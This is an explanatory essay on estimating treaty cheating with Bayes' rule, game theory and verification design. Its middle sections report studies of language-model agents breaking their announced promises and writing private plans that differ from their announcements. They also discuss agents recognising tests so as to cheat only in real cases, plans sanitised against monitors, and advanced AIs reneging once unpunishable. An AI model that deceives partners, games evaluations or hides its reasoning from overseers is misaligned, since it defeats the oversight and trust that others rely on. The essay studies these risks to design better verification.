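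So in both cases analysts could have done better by spending more time on the innocent hypothesis. They needed to ask what a complying Soviet Union or a disarmed Iraq would have looked like, and what evidence would be hard to explain if that hypothesis were true.

### When better verification leaves more doubt

The game theorist Barry O'Neill argued that a better verification system can produce more ambiguous evidence. One reason is deterrence. Suppose A raises its detection probability from 80% to 95% while its false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and most states that would have cheated now decide not to. The prior probability of cheating then falls from 10% to 1%.

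| Out of 1,000 states | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| States that cheat | 100 | 10 |
| Genuine alarms | 80 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49.5 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 64% | 16% |

There is much less cheating, but five out of six alarms are now false. Officials responding to them might conclude that the new system is worse. They might also keep treating each alarm as 64% likely to be genuine, and so accuse many honest states. To make alarms as convincing as before, A would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about a tenth of its old level. Better sensors don't always do that, because a more sensitive system also picks up more harmless activity.

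A could often resolve the doubt by inspecting B more closely, if B allowed it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states refuse such access. An agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other complies, but the same monitoring can reveal things that make a state easier to attack. When any monitoring thorough enough to verify compliance would also make a state too vulnerable, states go on arming even if both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

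*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the same trade-off among the main challenges for AI agreements, along with the uneven burden of proof for negative claims. Finding one hidden data centre would prove that B had cheated, but to be sure that B has none, A would need access to so much of B's territory that even an honest B would probably refuse.

B's refusal of an inspection is evidence of cheating, but its strength depends on what else B has to protect. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a party that won't cooperate is in violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Suppose a cheating state would refuse 60% of the time, and an honest one 20% of the time because it wants to protect its military secrets and AI model weights. A refusal then raises A's credence that B is cheating from 10% to 25%.

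The technology that Baker and colleagues recommend would change this by running inspectors' tests on secure hardware that reports little more than whether B has passed. B could then prove its compliance without giving away its models. If honest states then refused only 5% of the time, and cheats still refused 60% of the time, a refusal would raise A's credence to 57%. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined state. Until A can offer B a safe way to prove its compliance, A should be cautious about treating a refusal as proof of cheating.

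## When the counterparty is an AI agent

Suppose B has an AI agent, a language model, decide which data centres to list in its quarterly declarations. The agent may produce a dishonest list even if B's ministers want an honest one, so A has to judge the agent as well as the government. A probably understands the agent's motives less well than a minister's. But A may be able to experiment on a copy of the agent, read the plans the agent writes before acting, or inspect its code.

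### Assigned promises in one-shot games

Two studies from 2026 measured how often language models act differently from what they have announced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. The researchers gave each model the rules, told it to maximise its own outcome, and told it what it and the other players had publicly announced. The model then chose its action in private. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same temptations, and they covered every combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five players. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

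On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and group size hardly affected it.

The average breach rate includes promises that were profitable to keep, so it can understate how often a model breaks costly ones. In the Diner's Dilemma, several people split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. GPT-5 broke 50% of its promises in this game, always profitably, so it must have broken every promise to order the cheap dish and kept every promise to order the expensive one. In Public Goods, players can put up to five tokens into a shared pool but do best by keeping them all. GPT-5 broke 83% of its promises there, or five in six, which is consistent with contributing nothing whatever it announced. Qwen3-30B kept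 all its promises in the same game. A partner relying on a costly promise needs the breach rate for costly promises, which for GPT-5 in these two games was about 100%.

Some breaches do no harm. In Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. A player that has announced 5 while the others have announced 2 would get −4 by keeping its word and 2 by dropping to 2, and nobody else would lose anything. When a breach that helped the model without hurting the group was available, the models made one 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when one was available that helped the model at the group's expense. They also sometimes gave up payoff to help the group, mostly in a fishing game where the lake collapses if the total catch is too large. An estimator who treats every departure from an announcement as cheating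 will overestimate the danger from such a model.

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches and score it from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning, such as noting that the choice is private). For most models, the majority of breaches scored low. They conclude that the models were mostly pursuing the best payoff without reflecting on the promise, though they note that this method can't detect reasoning a model doesn't write down. They had asked only for brief reasoning, which makes omissions more likely. If they are right, many of the breaches weren't deliberate and so don't count as cheating, but a partner would lose just as much from them. Searching an agent's reasoning for words like "deceive" would miss most of these breaches.

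The models in this study hadn't made the promises themselves. The researchers argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but a model might equally be more likely to break a promise that someone else wrote for it.

### Ten rounds with the models' own promises

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the July study, avoids this problem. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds and chose their own announcements. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements, and then acted. Afterwards it saw all the actions and payoffs and gave each of the other agents a trust score from 1 to 5. The researchers included these scores in the agent's instructions for the next round.

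When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (a shared bill rewards expensive orders) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar (the bar is fun only if fewer than half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (the fishing game) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must bear a cost or all lose) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
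| Public Goods (a shared pool rewards free-riding) | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Claude's breach rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Llama had the highest average breach rate of the three models over the six games, at 64%, but it was by far the most reliable in the fishing game. A breach rate therefore describes a model in a particular game, and A could badly misjudge the declarations by relying on an average over games.

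How often an agent breaks its announcements also depends on who else is playing. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma when it played with four copies of itself, but only 21% when it announced first in a group with four Claude agents.

The cheating rate can also change quickly from round to round. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in the rest. The rate fell because Claude mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish. It kept ordering the expensive one, and its payoffs stayed at about 2, which is what everyone gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. Each run of ten rounds also started with no memory of earlier runs, so a partner who met a fresh copy would face the first-round rate again. If B restarts its agent every quarter, a good record from the previous quarter may be little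 help in predicting the next one.

Llama and GPT agents had similar rates of dishonesty in the Diner's Dilemma (98% and 97%), but they broke their word in different ways. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, which left their partners better off than if they had kept their word, and they earned 2.99 each. The GPT agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00 each.

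The trust scores generally rose as breach rates fell, but they were not always well calibrated. GPT agents gave one another an average of 2.8 in El Farol, where they broke 49% of their announcements, and only 2.1 in Public Goods, where they broke 26%. The scores measured only whether announcements were accurate. Llama agents gave one another about 1.1 in the Diner's Dilemma, although they did better there than either of the other models. If A asks an AI agent how far it trusts another, A should check how often past scores of 2 or 4 were followed by a breach rather than read the score as a probability.

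### Mixed groups

When different models played the Diner's Dilemma together, some earned more than others. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

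Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. Llama therefore orders cheap dishes after the others promise to, then pays for their expensive ones. Their other results cast some doubt on this explanation. Llama also ordered cheap dishes when playing with copies of itself, which usually announced expensive ones, so it may simply prefer cheap dishes whatever others say. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 a round, 2.85 more than the GPT agents.

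Whatever the cause, the payoff gaps show that honesty isn't the only thing to check before two agents make a deal. If A's agent treats "we will declare the site" as a promise and B's treats it as an opening remark, A could lose even though neither agent meant to deceive. Both sides could reduce this risk by specifying in the agreement which messages count as commitments. The researchers suggest testing whether such explicit instructions would help.

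They also warn that their rates "should not be cited as estimates of deception in deployed systems". They tested three models in six simple games and told the agents to maximise their own payoffs. A company that deploys an agent might instead tell it to keep its commitments. The studies are better evidence of how much the rate of deception can vary than of what it would be in any real agreement.

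### Testing copies

With a copy of B's agent, A could run 300 mock declarations in about a day, while B would take 75 years to file that many real ones at one per quarter. If none of the mock declarations left anything out, the upper bound on B's breach rate would be about 1% by the rule of three.

A can also use a copy to run experiments that would be too dangerous to try on the real B. A can't learn whether B would comply without inspectors if the inspectors never leave, but it can tell a copy that they have gone. It can also tell the copy that the treaty expires tomorrow, or that a hidden data centre would give B a decisive lead, and change one detail at a time. It can then erase the copy's memory and start again, so that the copy doesn't learn from the experiment.

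The 300 trials need to be different from one another. In the April study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same action all five times in 93% of scenarios, so repeating a scenario added very little information. For Qwen3-30B, the figure was only 22%. Suppose A runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.9. By the formula used earlier for reports that share a source, each set of ten counts as about 1.1 independent trials. The 300 runs then count as about 33, which raises the upper bound from 1% to 9%.

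A must also test the agent that B will actually use. An agent's conduct depends on its underlying model, its instructions, its tools and the other agents it deals with. B could give A an honest version to test and run a different one, or replace the agent a month after the test. A would therefore need a way to check that the files running in B's ministry match the ones it tested, and would need to repeat the tests after each update.

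Finally, the same model may be deployed in many places. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. If instead they share a flaw that a rare event has a 0.1% chance of triggering, the chance of any breach is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 copies would breach at once. A can't determine which of these situations it is in by testing a single copy.

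### When the agent recognises a test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. An agent that can tell a test from real use could behave well whenever A tests it, and so pool with honest agents, as an opportunist does by keeping its small promises.

Models can already tell tests from real use to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score implies that, given one transcript of each kind, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. That model is more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

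Even 0.83 could be enough to defeat A's tests, because an opportunist can choose to cheat only when it is very sure that a case is real. Suppose the agent's impressions of how real a case seems follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real cases, far enough apart to give a score of 0.83. If the agent sets its threshold so high that it mistakes only one test in 1,000 for a real case, it has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests (0.999^300) but will still recognise and cheat in about 4% of real cases, four times the upper bound that A calculated.

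More tests would help against this agent, since it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000. But more tests don't help if they all share a feature that reveals they are tests, such as data centres with invented names. Suppose A starts with a 10% credence that the agent is an opportunist, and thinks there is a 50% chance that an opportunist could recognise all of A's tests. Even if an opportunist that couldn't recognise them would be certain to fail, a clean result lowers A's credence only to about 5%, however many tests A runs.

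A could build its tests from old declarations so that they look like ordinary work. It could also make some real declarations look like tests. An opportunist that can't tell the two apart has to behave well in both, which protects A even if A never identifies the opportunist.

In both studies by Shi and colleagues, the researchers told the models that they were playing a strategic game. A model might break its word more readily in a game than in a real deal, just as honest people bluff at poker. Or it might behave better because it thinks the game is a test of its honesty. These results don't show which effect is larger.

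### Reading the agent's plan

Many AI agents write out a plan before they act, and A might ask to see it. In the July study's conditions with the most breaches, over 90% of breaches came after a private plan that already differed from the announcement. But to use a plan as evidence, A also needs to know how often such plans come before a kept promise. The table below uses the study's figures for groups made up of a single model in games with only two possible actions.

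| Model and game | Chance of a breach if the plan matched the announcement | Chance of a breach if the plan differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 0.7% | 100% |
| Claude, El Farol Bar | 19% | 55% |
| Claude, Volunteer's Dilemma | 48% | 96% |
| GPT, El Farol Bar | 42% | 76% |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 35% | 7% |

In the first row, anyone who could read Claude's plan could have predicted its action almost exactly. In the last row, a suspicious plan was a sign that GPT would keep its word. In most of GPT's breaches in that game, its plan had matched its announcement, which suggests that it changed its decision after receiving the other announcements. A therefore has to estimate how well a plan predicts behavior separately for each kind of agreement, as it did for the breach rate.

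These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers showed each agent its plan again just before it acted, which may have made it more likely to follow the plan. They had also told the agents that nobody else in the game would see the plan. An agent that knows A is reading has a reason to write an innocent-looking plan, and if developers penalise models for suspicious plans, the models may learn to leave out the suspicious parts. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

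Even so, plans can reveal things that a good record doesn't show. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the actions, written reasoning and messages of 11 models across 24 games. In some cases, it found that models cooperated while reasoning opportunistically, which scores based on results alone would miss. It also found that human players were much more consistent than the models across the three measures, so A should be less willing to infer an AI agent's reasons from its conduct than it would be with a person.

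### Reading the agent's code

If A can read the program that will make B's decisions, it may not need to estimate the probability that B will cheat. Game theorists have studied an extreme case, in which two players of the prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that this makes cooperation possible even if the game is played only once. Suppose both players submit a program with the rule "comply if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise cheat". Both programs then comply, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program while the other keeps this one, the other's program cheats, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is what game theorists call a program equilibrium.

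This equilibrium is fragile because an extra space in one of the programs would end the cooperation, and two states' agents would certainly have different code. Researchers have therefore designed programs that respond to what the other program does, whatever its exact text. One, FairBot, complies only if it can prove that the other program will comply with it. Two FairBots comply with each other even if their programmers used different languages.

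Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. It complies outright 1% of the time, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its decision. When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each program has a 1% chance of complying outright, which ends the chain, so the chain lasts about 100 levels on average. Every program along it then copies the decision to comply. A player whose program always cheats would get 4 in the 1% of cases where the other program complies outright and 1 in the rest. The average is 1.03, much less than the 3 from complying.

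In these models, a player who reads the other's program can put the probability of cheating at 0 or 1. With real agents, A also has to be sure that B will run the program it has shown, which is the same difficulty as with copies. And a language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules, so A can't produce the kind of proof about B's agent that FairBot needs.

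Simulation looks more practical because A can run a model without understanding it. But a real agent may be able to tell that it is in a simulation by checking the date, searching the internet or noticing that the details of its situation seem invented. A program in the formal game can't tell, because its only information is the two source codes.

If A and B both use the same model, each might reason that they will choose alike and that it should therefore comply. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. GPT-5.2 agents evidently didn't act on it in the Diner's Dilemma, where they ordered the expensive dish alongside four copies of themselves, although the researchers hadn't told them who the others were.

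### Revealing secrets on conditions

Code could also help with the previous section's problem that inspections reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. One has a strong army, and could get a better offer and avoid a war by proving it. But its army also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors measuring its strength would find out which.

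Suppose the first country would gain 1 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 2 from an attack on the wrong one. If it has to guess with even odds, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it won't attack unless its inspectors learn the right place. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two may go to war over a fact that one of them could have proved.

With conditional disclosure, each side submits a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program is committed to the agreed terms, which here would include not attacking the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be if the others did their best to punish it. This includes outcomes without waste, such as a settlement that avoids war.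 They adapt Oesterheld's simulation method to keep the two programs from waiting for each other forever.

Like the secure testing hardware described earlier, this would make a refusal to disclose much stronger evidence of cheating. But the theorem holds only if nobody can escape a commitment or fake a disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that systems at the time could not meet these conditions, and they present their result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve.

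### Whether advanced AIs would keep their promises

Some researchers think that promises from a sufficiently advanced AI are worth nothing. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an AI that humans could still shut down, which offers them a share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence. The article predicts that the AI would break this promise for two reasons. It probably wouldn't value promise-keeping for its own sake, because human honour is an accident of how people evolved and training is unlikely to reproduce it. And nobody could punish the AI once it was a superintelligence.

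In the terms used earlier, the AI would be an opportunist. The compliance condition depends on the gap between the payoffs from cooperation and punishment (R − P). If humans can't punish the AI, this gap is zero, and an opportunist will cheat however patient it is.

The authors argue that if an AI offered to bind itself in advance, humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. They compare the offer to a used car that costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying it makes sense only if the buyer is more than 80% sure that it works, and the seller's assurances don't help, because a dishonest seller would give them too. The authors accept that two superintelligences could solve this problem by reading each other's minds, much as two FairBots do, but they don't think humans could take part.

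The case for making deals with AIs assumes systems that humans can still hold to account. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI that can gain from repeated trade has something to lose by cheating, and so do the humans who trade with it. The CoopEval tests of current models, described earlier, give this some support. Contracts with payments attached worked better than any other arrangement tested, though the rules of the game guaranteed the payments.

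These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the MIRI researchers concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They object that the promise may not bind the smarter system that comes later, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. This matters even for modest contracts. With the payoffs used for the compliance condition and a 50% chance of detection, an AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to comply, so an AI with a discount factor of 0.8 would comply. But if it expects a 30% chance each year that an upgrade will put it out of the courts' reach, its effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and it will cheat.

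The main remaining disagreement is how likely a disposition to keep promises is to survive as an AI becomes more capable. Developers can select directly for honesty, which evolution never did, so there is reason to put the chance higher than MIRI does. MIRI replies that training might produce only a distorted version of promise-keeping, which would fail to protect anyone once the AI was powerful enough. Testing copies can't settle this, because the only copies available are of the weaker system. It is therefore safer to make deals in which the AI does its part while it is still weak, such as pointing out flaws in its own safeguards now in return for a payment later.

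### Whether an AI could believe a human promise

A deal of this kind moves the risk of being cheated to the AI, which has to estimate whether the humans will pay. It would have good reasons to doubt them. According to If Anyone Builds It, ChatGPT in mid-2024 sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some people considered it normal to make such promises with no intention of paying. If Anyone Builds It says this was wrong, and that nobody should make a promise to an AI without meaning to keep it, even for research. It also cites the treaties that European powers broke with Native American tribes that could no longer resist them, as evidence that human honour often fails when one side is far more powerful. This history applies at least as well to promises that humans make to an AI they can switch off.

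Suppose an AI receives 1,000 offers of payment that look alike to it. If 990 are tests or tricks, 10 are sincere, and people honour nine of the sincere ones, the AI should put the chance of payment at 0.9% and accept only if the payment is worth more than 111 times what it gives up. A sincere developer can't solve this by saying it is sincere, because tricksters say so too. The AI usually has no memory of earlier deals, can't check a bank account on its own, and sees only what its developer shows it.

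A developer who wanted an AI to believe its offers would need to take steps that are hard to fake. It could put money into a trust with independent trustees, publish the terms, and pay on every deal, so that later models would learn of the payments from their training data. If the law allowed an AI or its trustee to sue, as Salib and Goldstein propose, breaking a promise would also expose the developer to a lawsuit. The developer would also have to stop using false offers in its own tests. If it cut the 990 false offers to 10 and still honoured nine of the 10 sincere ones, the AI's estimate would rise from 0.9% to 45%.

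## Limits of the estimate

Two of A's analysts look at the new power lines from the first example. They agree that such lines are four times as likely if B is cheating, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. One analyst's estimate of the probability that B is cheating rises from 1% to 4%, and the other's rises from 20% to 50%. The photograph can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about how likely cheating was before they saw it.

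### When the prior decides

The second analyst's odds of cheating (1:4) are about 25 times the first's (1:99). They stay 25 times as high however much evidence the two share, since both multiply their odds by the same ratios. The probabilities do come together in the end, because all very high odds mean a probability close to 1:

| Independent items of evidence, each with a ratio of 4 | Started at 1% | Started at 20% |
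|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 80% |
| 3 | 39% | 94% |
| 5 | 91% | 99.6% |

The first two items of evidence widen the gap between the analysts' estimates from 19 percentage points to 66. Bayesians usually reply to worries about priors that enough evidence makes them matter little, and five items are nearly enough here. But a careful cheat may never leave five independent traces, so in a real dispute the evidence could easily run out while the gap is at its widest.

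Reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the prior lets a minister who rejects the analyst's prior still use the evidence. The analyst can also report how high the prior must be for cheating to be more likely than not. After one item of evidence with a ratio of 4, the prior must be above 20%, and after two such items, above about 6%. The minister then only has to judge whether the prior for a treaty like this one is above 6%, which depends on which similar treaties are used for comparison.

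### Parties that start from different priors

Two parties to a treaty may not know that they disagree about how likely cheating is, and this can end the treaty even if both want to keep it. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. His post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* concerns developers who each release an AI agent to act for them. In the usual solution for games with private information, every player starts from the same prior about everyone's hidden traits. Clifton argues that agents from different developers won't share a prior unless the developers arrange it, and may not know each other's priors.

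His example is a threat, which we can adapt to the cap. A tells B that it will end the treaty unless B opens a suspicious site. B can't tell whether A is bluffing or has bound itself to leave. B would lose secrets worth 10 by opening the site, and would lose 100 if the treaty ended. B will therefore open the site only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A has bound itself. A believes B puts this chance at 20%, so A binds itself, expecting B to give in. But B puts it at 5% and refuses. The treaty ends, which is the worst outcome for both.

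The treaty ends only because A is wrong about B's credence. If both had worked from 5%, A would have known that the threat would fail and wouldn't have bound itself, and if both had worked from 20%, B would have opened the site.

The two sides can't solve this by telling each other their credences, because B would gain by understating how seriously it takes the threat. Clifton suggests they agree in advance on a method for calculating a shared credence from data both can see, at least for the most dangerous situations. A reader of the post objected in the comments that developers who could coordinate this closely might as well build a single agent. Another replied that agreeing on a prior may take much less coordination than building one. The reply seems right for states, since A and B could write into the treaty how much an alarm from a shared sensor should count, even though they would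 never merge their governments.

### Estimates that change what they measure

A's estimate may itself affect the chance that B will cheat, a possibility we have ignored so far. If B learns of A's suspicion, B may expect A to leave the treaty soon and see less reason to protect the relationship.

Suppose the chance that B will cheat is 0.05 + 0.6p when B knows that A suspects it at p. If A announces 5%, the true chance becomes 8%. If A announces 30%, it becomes 23%. The only announcement that comes out right is the one that solves

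p = 0.05 + 0.6p

which is 0.05/0.4, or 12.5%. A would also get there by trial and error. Starting from 5% and revising each time, it would announce 8%, then 9.8%, then 10.9%, and so on towards 12.5%.

Suspicion can also reduce cheating, for example if B expects a suspicious A to inspect more. If B's chance of cheating is 0.3 − 0.5p, where p is A's estimate of that chance, the self-consistent estimate is 20%.

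More than one estimate may be self-consistent if B's probability of cheating rises steeply with A's suspicion. Suppose that probability is 5% while A's suspicion is at or below 20%, and 85% once it reaches 60%, rising linearly in between. Estimates of 5%, 35% and 85% are then all self-consistent. The middle one is unstable, so a two-point difference in A's starting estimate decides whether the treaty works. If A starts at 36%, its successive revisions are 37%, 39%, 43%, 51%, 67% and 85%. If it starts at 34%, they are 33%, 31%, 27%, 19% and 5%.

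If B's response changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no self-consistent value. Suppose B always complies when A announces a probability of cheating above 50%, because it then expects an inspection, and always cheats when the announced figure is below 50%. An announcement of 40% makes cheating certain, and one of 60% makes compliance certain. An announcement can be correct only if it is exactly 50% and B responds by cheating with probability 50%.

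B may change its behavior in response to A's estimate. A can largely correct for this by estimating B's response and finding a probability that stays accurate after B responds, though B's response is harder to estimate than its past conduct. A could also keep its estimate secret, but B may still infer it from A's inspections and military spending. Sometimes more than one probability would prove accurate if B believed it. If 5% and 85% both would, A has good reason to announce 5%, because B would then be less likely to cheat.

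### The spiral of suspicion

The assurance game, which we met earlier as the trust dilemma, shows how suspicion can produce cheating between two states that would both rather comply. These payoffs are typical:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will cheat with probability q, A gets 3(1 − q) on average by complying and 2(1 − q) + q by cheating. Complying is at least as good when q is 50% or less. The same is true for B, so each state's decision depends on how likely it thinks the other is to cheat.

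A may cheat even if it is fairly sure that B has good intentions. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B would prefer a working treaty and a 20% chance that B is greedy and will cheat whatever happens. A also thinks that if B isn't greedy, there is a 40% chance that it will cheat anyway because it is afraid of A. A's estimate of the chance that B will cheat is then 20% + 80% × 40%, or 52%, so A cheats on the treaty.

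The political scientist Andrew Kydd has used games of this kind to study mistrust between states, including how it can build up. In our example, suppose each state starts with a 20% credence that the other is greedy, and for now ignores the risk that the other might cheat out of fear. A begins to stockpile chips as a precaution, which the treaty allows. B thinks a greedy state would certainly do this and an honest one would do it half the time, so its credence that A is greedy rises to 33%. B responds with a stockpile of its own, and A's credence rises to 33% too. If both add to their stockpiles twice more, the credences rise to 50% and then 67%, and each state cheats in self-defence although neither was greedy.

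Both states apply Bayes' rule correctly, but their likelihoods are wrong because each ignores the other's reactions to it. If A realised that an honest B would match A's stockpile 95% of the time, B's three rounds of stockpiling would raise A's credence only to 23%. B's would rise further, to 36%, because A's first stockpile was unprovoked. Both figures are below 50%, so both states would continue to comply.

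Once a spiral has started, either side can try to reverse it with a gesture that a greedy state would be unlikely to make. Kydd calls this reassurance through costly signals. If an honest state would open a secret site to inspectors 50% of the time and a greedy one 10% of the time, opening it lowers the other side's credence that the state is greedy from 67% to 29%. A gesture that involves no risk or sacrifice would have no effect, because a greedy state would be just as likely to make it.

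*Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is either an honest type, which always cooperates, or a strategic type, which suffers a moral penalty if it cheats an honest partner. When trust is low, a strategic player becomes less willing to cooperate as its strategic partners become more willing, because it has more to gain by cheating them. When trust is higher, it becomes more willing as they do, and the game starts to resemble the assurance game. These results bear on whether A should let B know how much A trusts B.

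The switch happens when the credence that the partner is honest equals (b − 1)/m, where b − 1 is the net gain from cheating a strategic partner who cooperates and m is the moral cost. In one illustration, the gain is 2 and the moral cost is 50, so the switch happens at a credence of only 4%. Just above that level, the game has three equilibria, including one in which everybody cooperates, so A can't work out B's conduct from the level of trust alone.

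Lukyanov and Li then compare players who know each other's level of trust with players who don't. In the case they solve in full, this knowledge makes cooperation more likely when trust is low and less likely when trust is high. The result is only weak guidance for a treaty, because their game is played once and the moral cost is central to it. It does suggest that publishing every estimate isn't always the best policy.

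### Whether strategic parties can learn to predict each other

If A and B deal with each other for long enough, their estimates may become accurate wherever they started. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves a result of this kind for games that repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, holds beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses whatever maximises its expected payoff. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

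The beliefs are compatible if each player gives the others' true strategies some positive weight, however small. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is enough because the weight A gives the true strategy grows whenever that strategy predicts events better than A's overall forecast does, and the weight can't exceed 1. A similar argument gave the earlier limit on how often good conduct can surprise an observer.

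The theorem guarantees accurate predictions, but not compliance. Suppose each player believes that the other will comply until some unknown date or until somebody cheats, and then cheat forever. The best reply to such beliefs is a strategy of the same form, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. They end up either complying forever or cheating forever, and in both cases they predict each other correctly.

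Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this example no longer works if tit-for-tat is added to the list of possible strategies, because the best reply may no longer be on the list. After both sides have cheated, for instance, A might comply once to see whether B copies it, which neither tit-for-tat nor any of the original strategies would do. If B's list doesn't include a strategy that does this, B no longer has a grain of truth about A.

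*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this problem is common. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain it wouldn't use. Roughly, a player's beliefs are diverse if the player takes simple variations on a strategy as seriously as the strategy itself. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a more general kind of diversity.

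In a game of hide and seek, for example, A inspects one of two sites each month, and B picks one for its secret work. A has a list of patterns B might follow, such as "always north" or "alternate", and can learn any of them. If B understands A's method, B will go each month to the site A thinks less likely. That rule can't be on A's list, or A would have learned it and started catching B. Adding it to the list would change A's predictions, and therefore B's best rule.

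In 2001 the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. In hide and seek, as in the inspection game, a rational party randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding a small random amount to each payoff reduces the probability of an exact tie to zero, so neither party randomises. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them could predict the other but irrationally fails to exploit this.

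These results are most discouraging for games of pure conflict. Norman (2022) replies to Nachbar in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every possible strategy. Under this weaker requirement, they can learn to reach equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The assurance game is a coordination game, so A and B may be more likely to learn whether the other will comply than where a determined cheat will hide.

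Leike and colleagues offer a more general answer by constructing a set of strategies that includes everything a computer program could do, together with the best replies to beliefs about that set. The construction relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some number, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program that queried the oracle for its own more likely output and then produced the other one would seem to create a contradiction. Random answers with even odds prevent this, just as B's coin toss made an estimate of 50% correct.

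Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the set because the set contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in it can imitate, and one of his conditions rules this out. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because their argument needs payoffs that can shift by any real number, which the set doesn't allow for. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that it hadn't fully proved its claim for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supplied a proof.

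This solves the mathematical problem but gives little practical help. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but nobody can tell how close it has come. Everyone must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, but rival intelligence services fit neither description.

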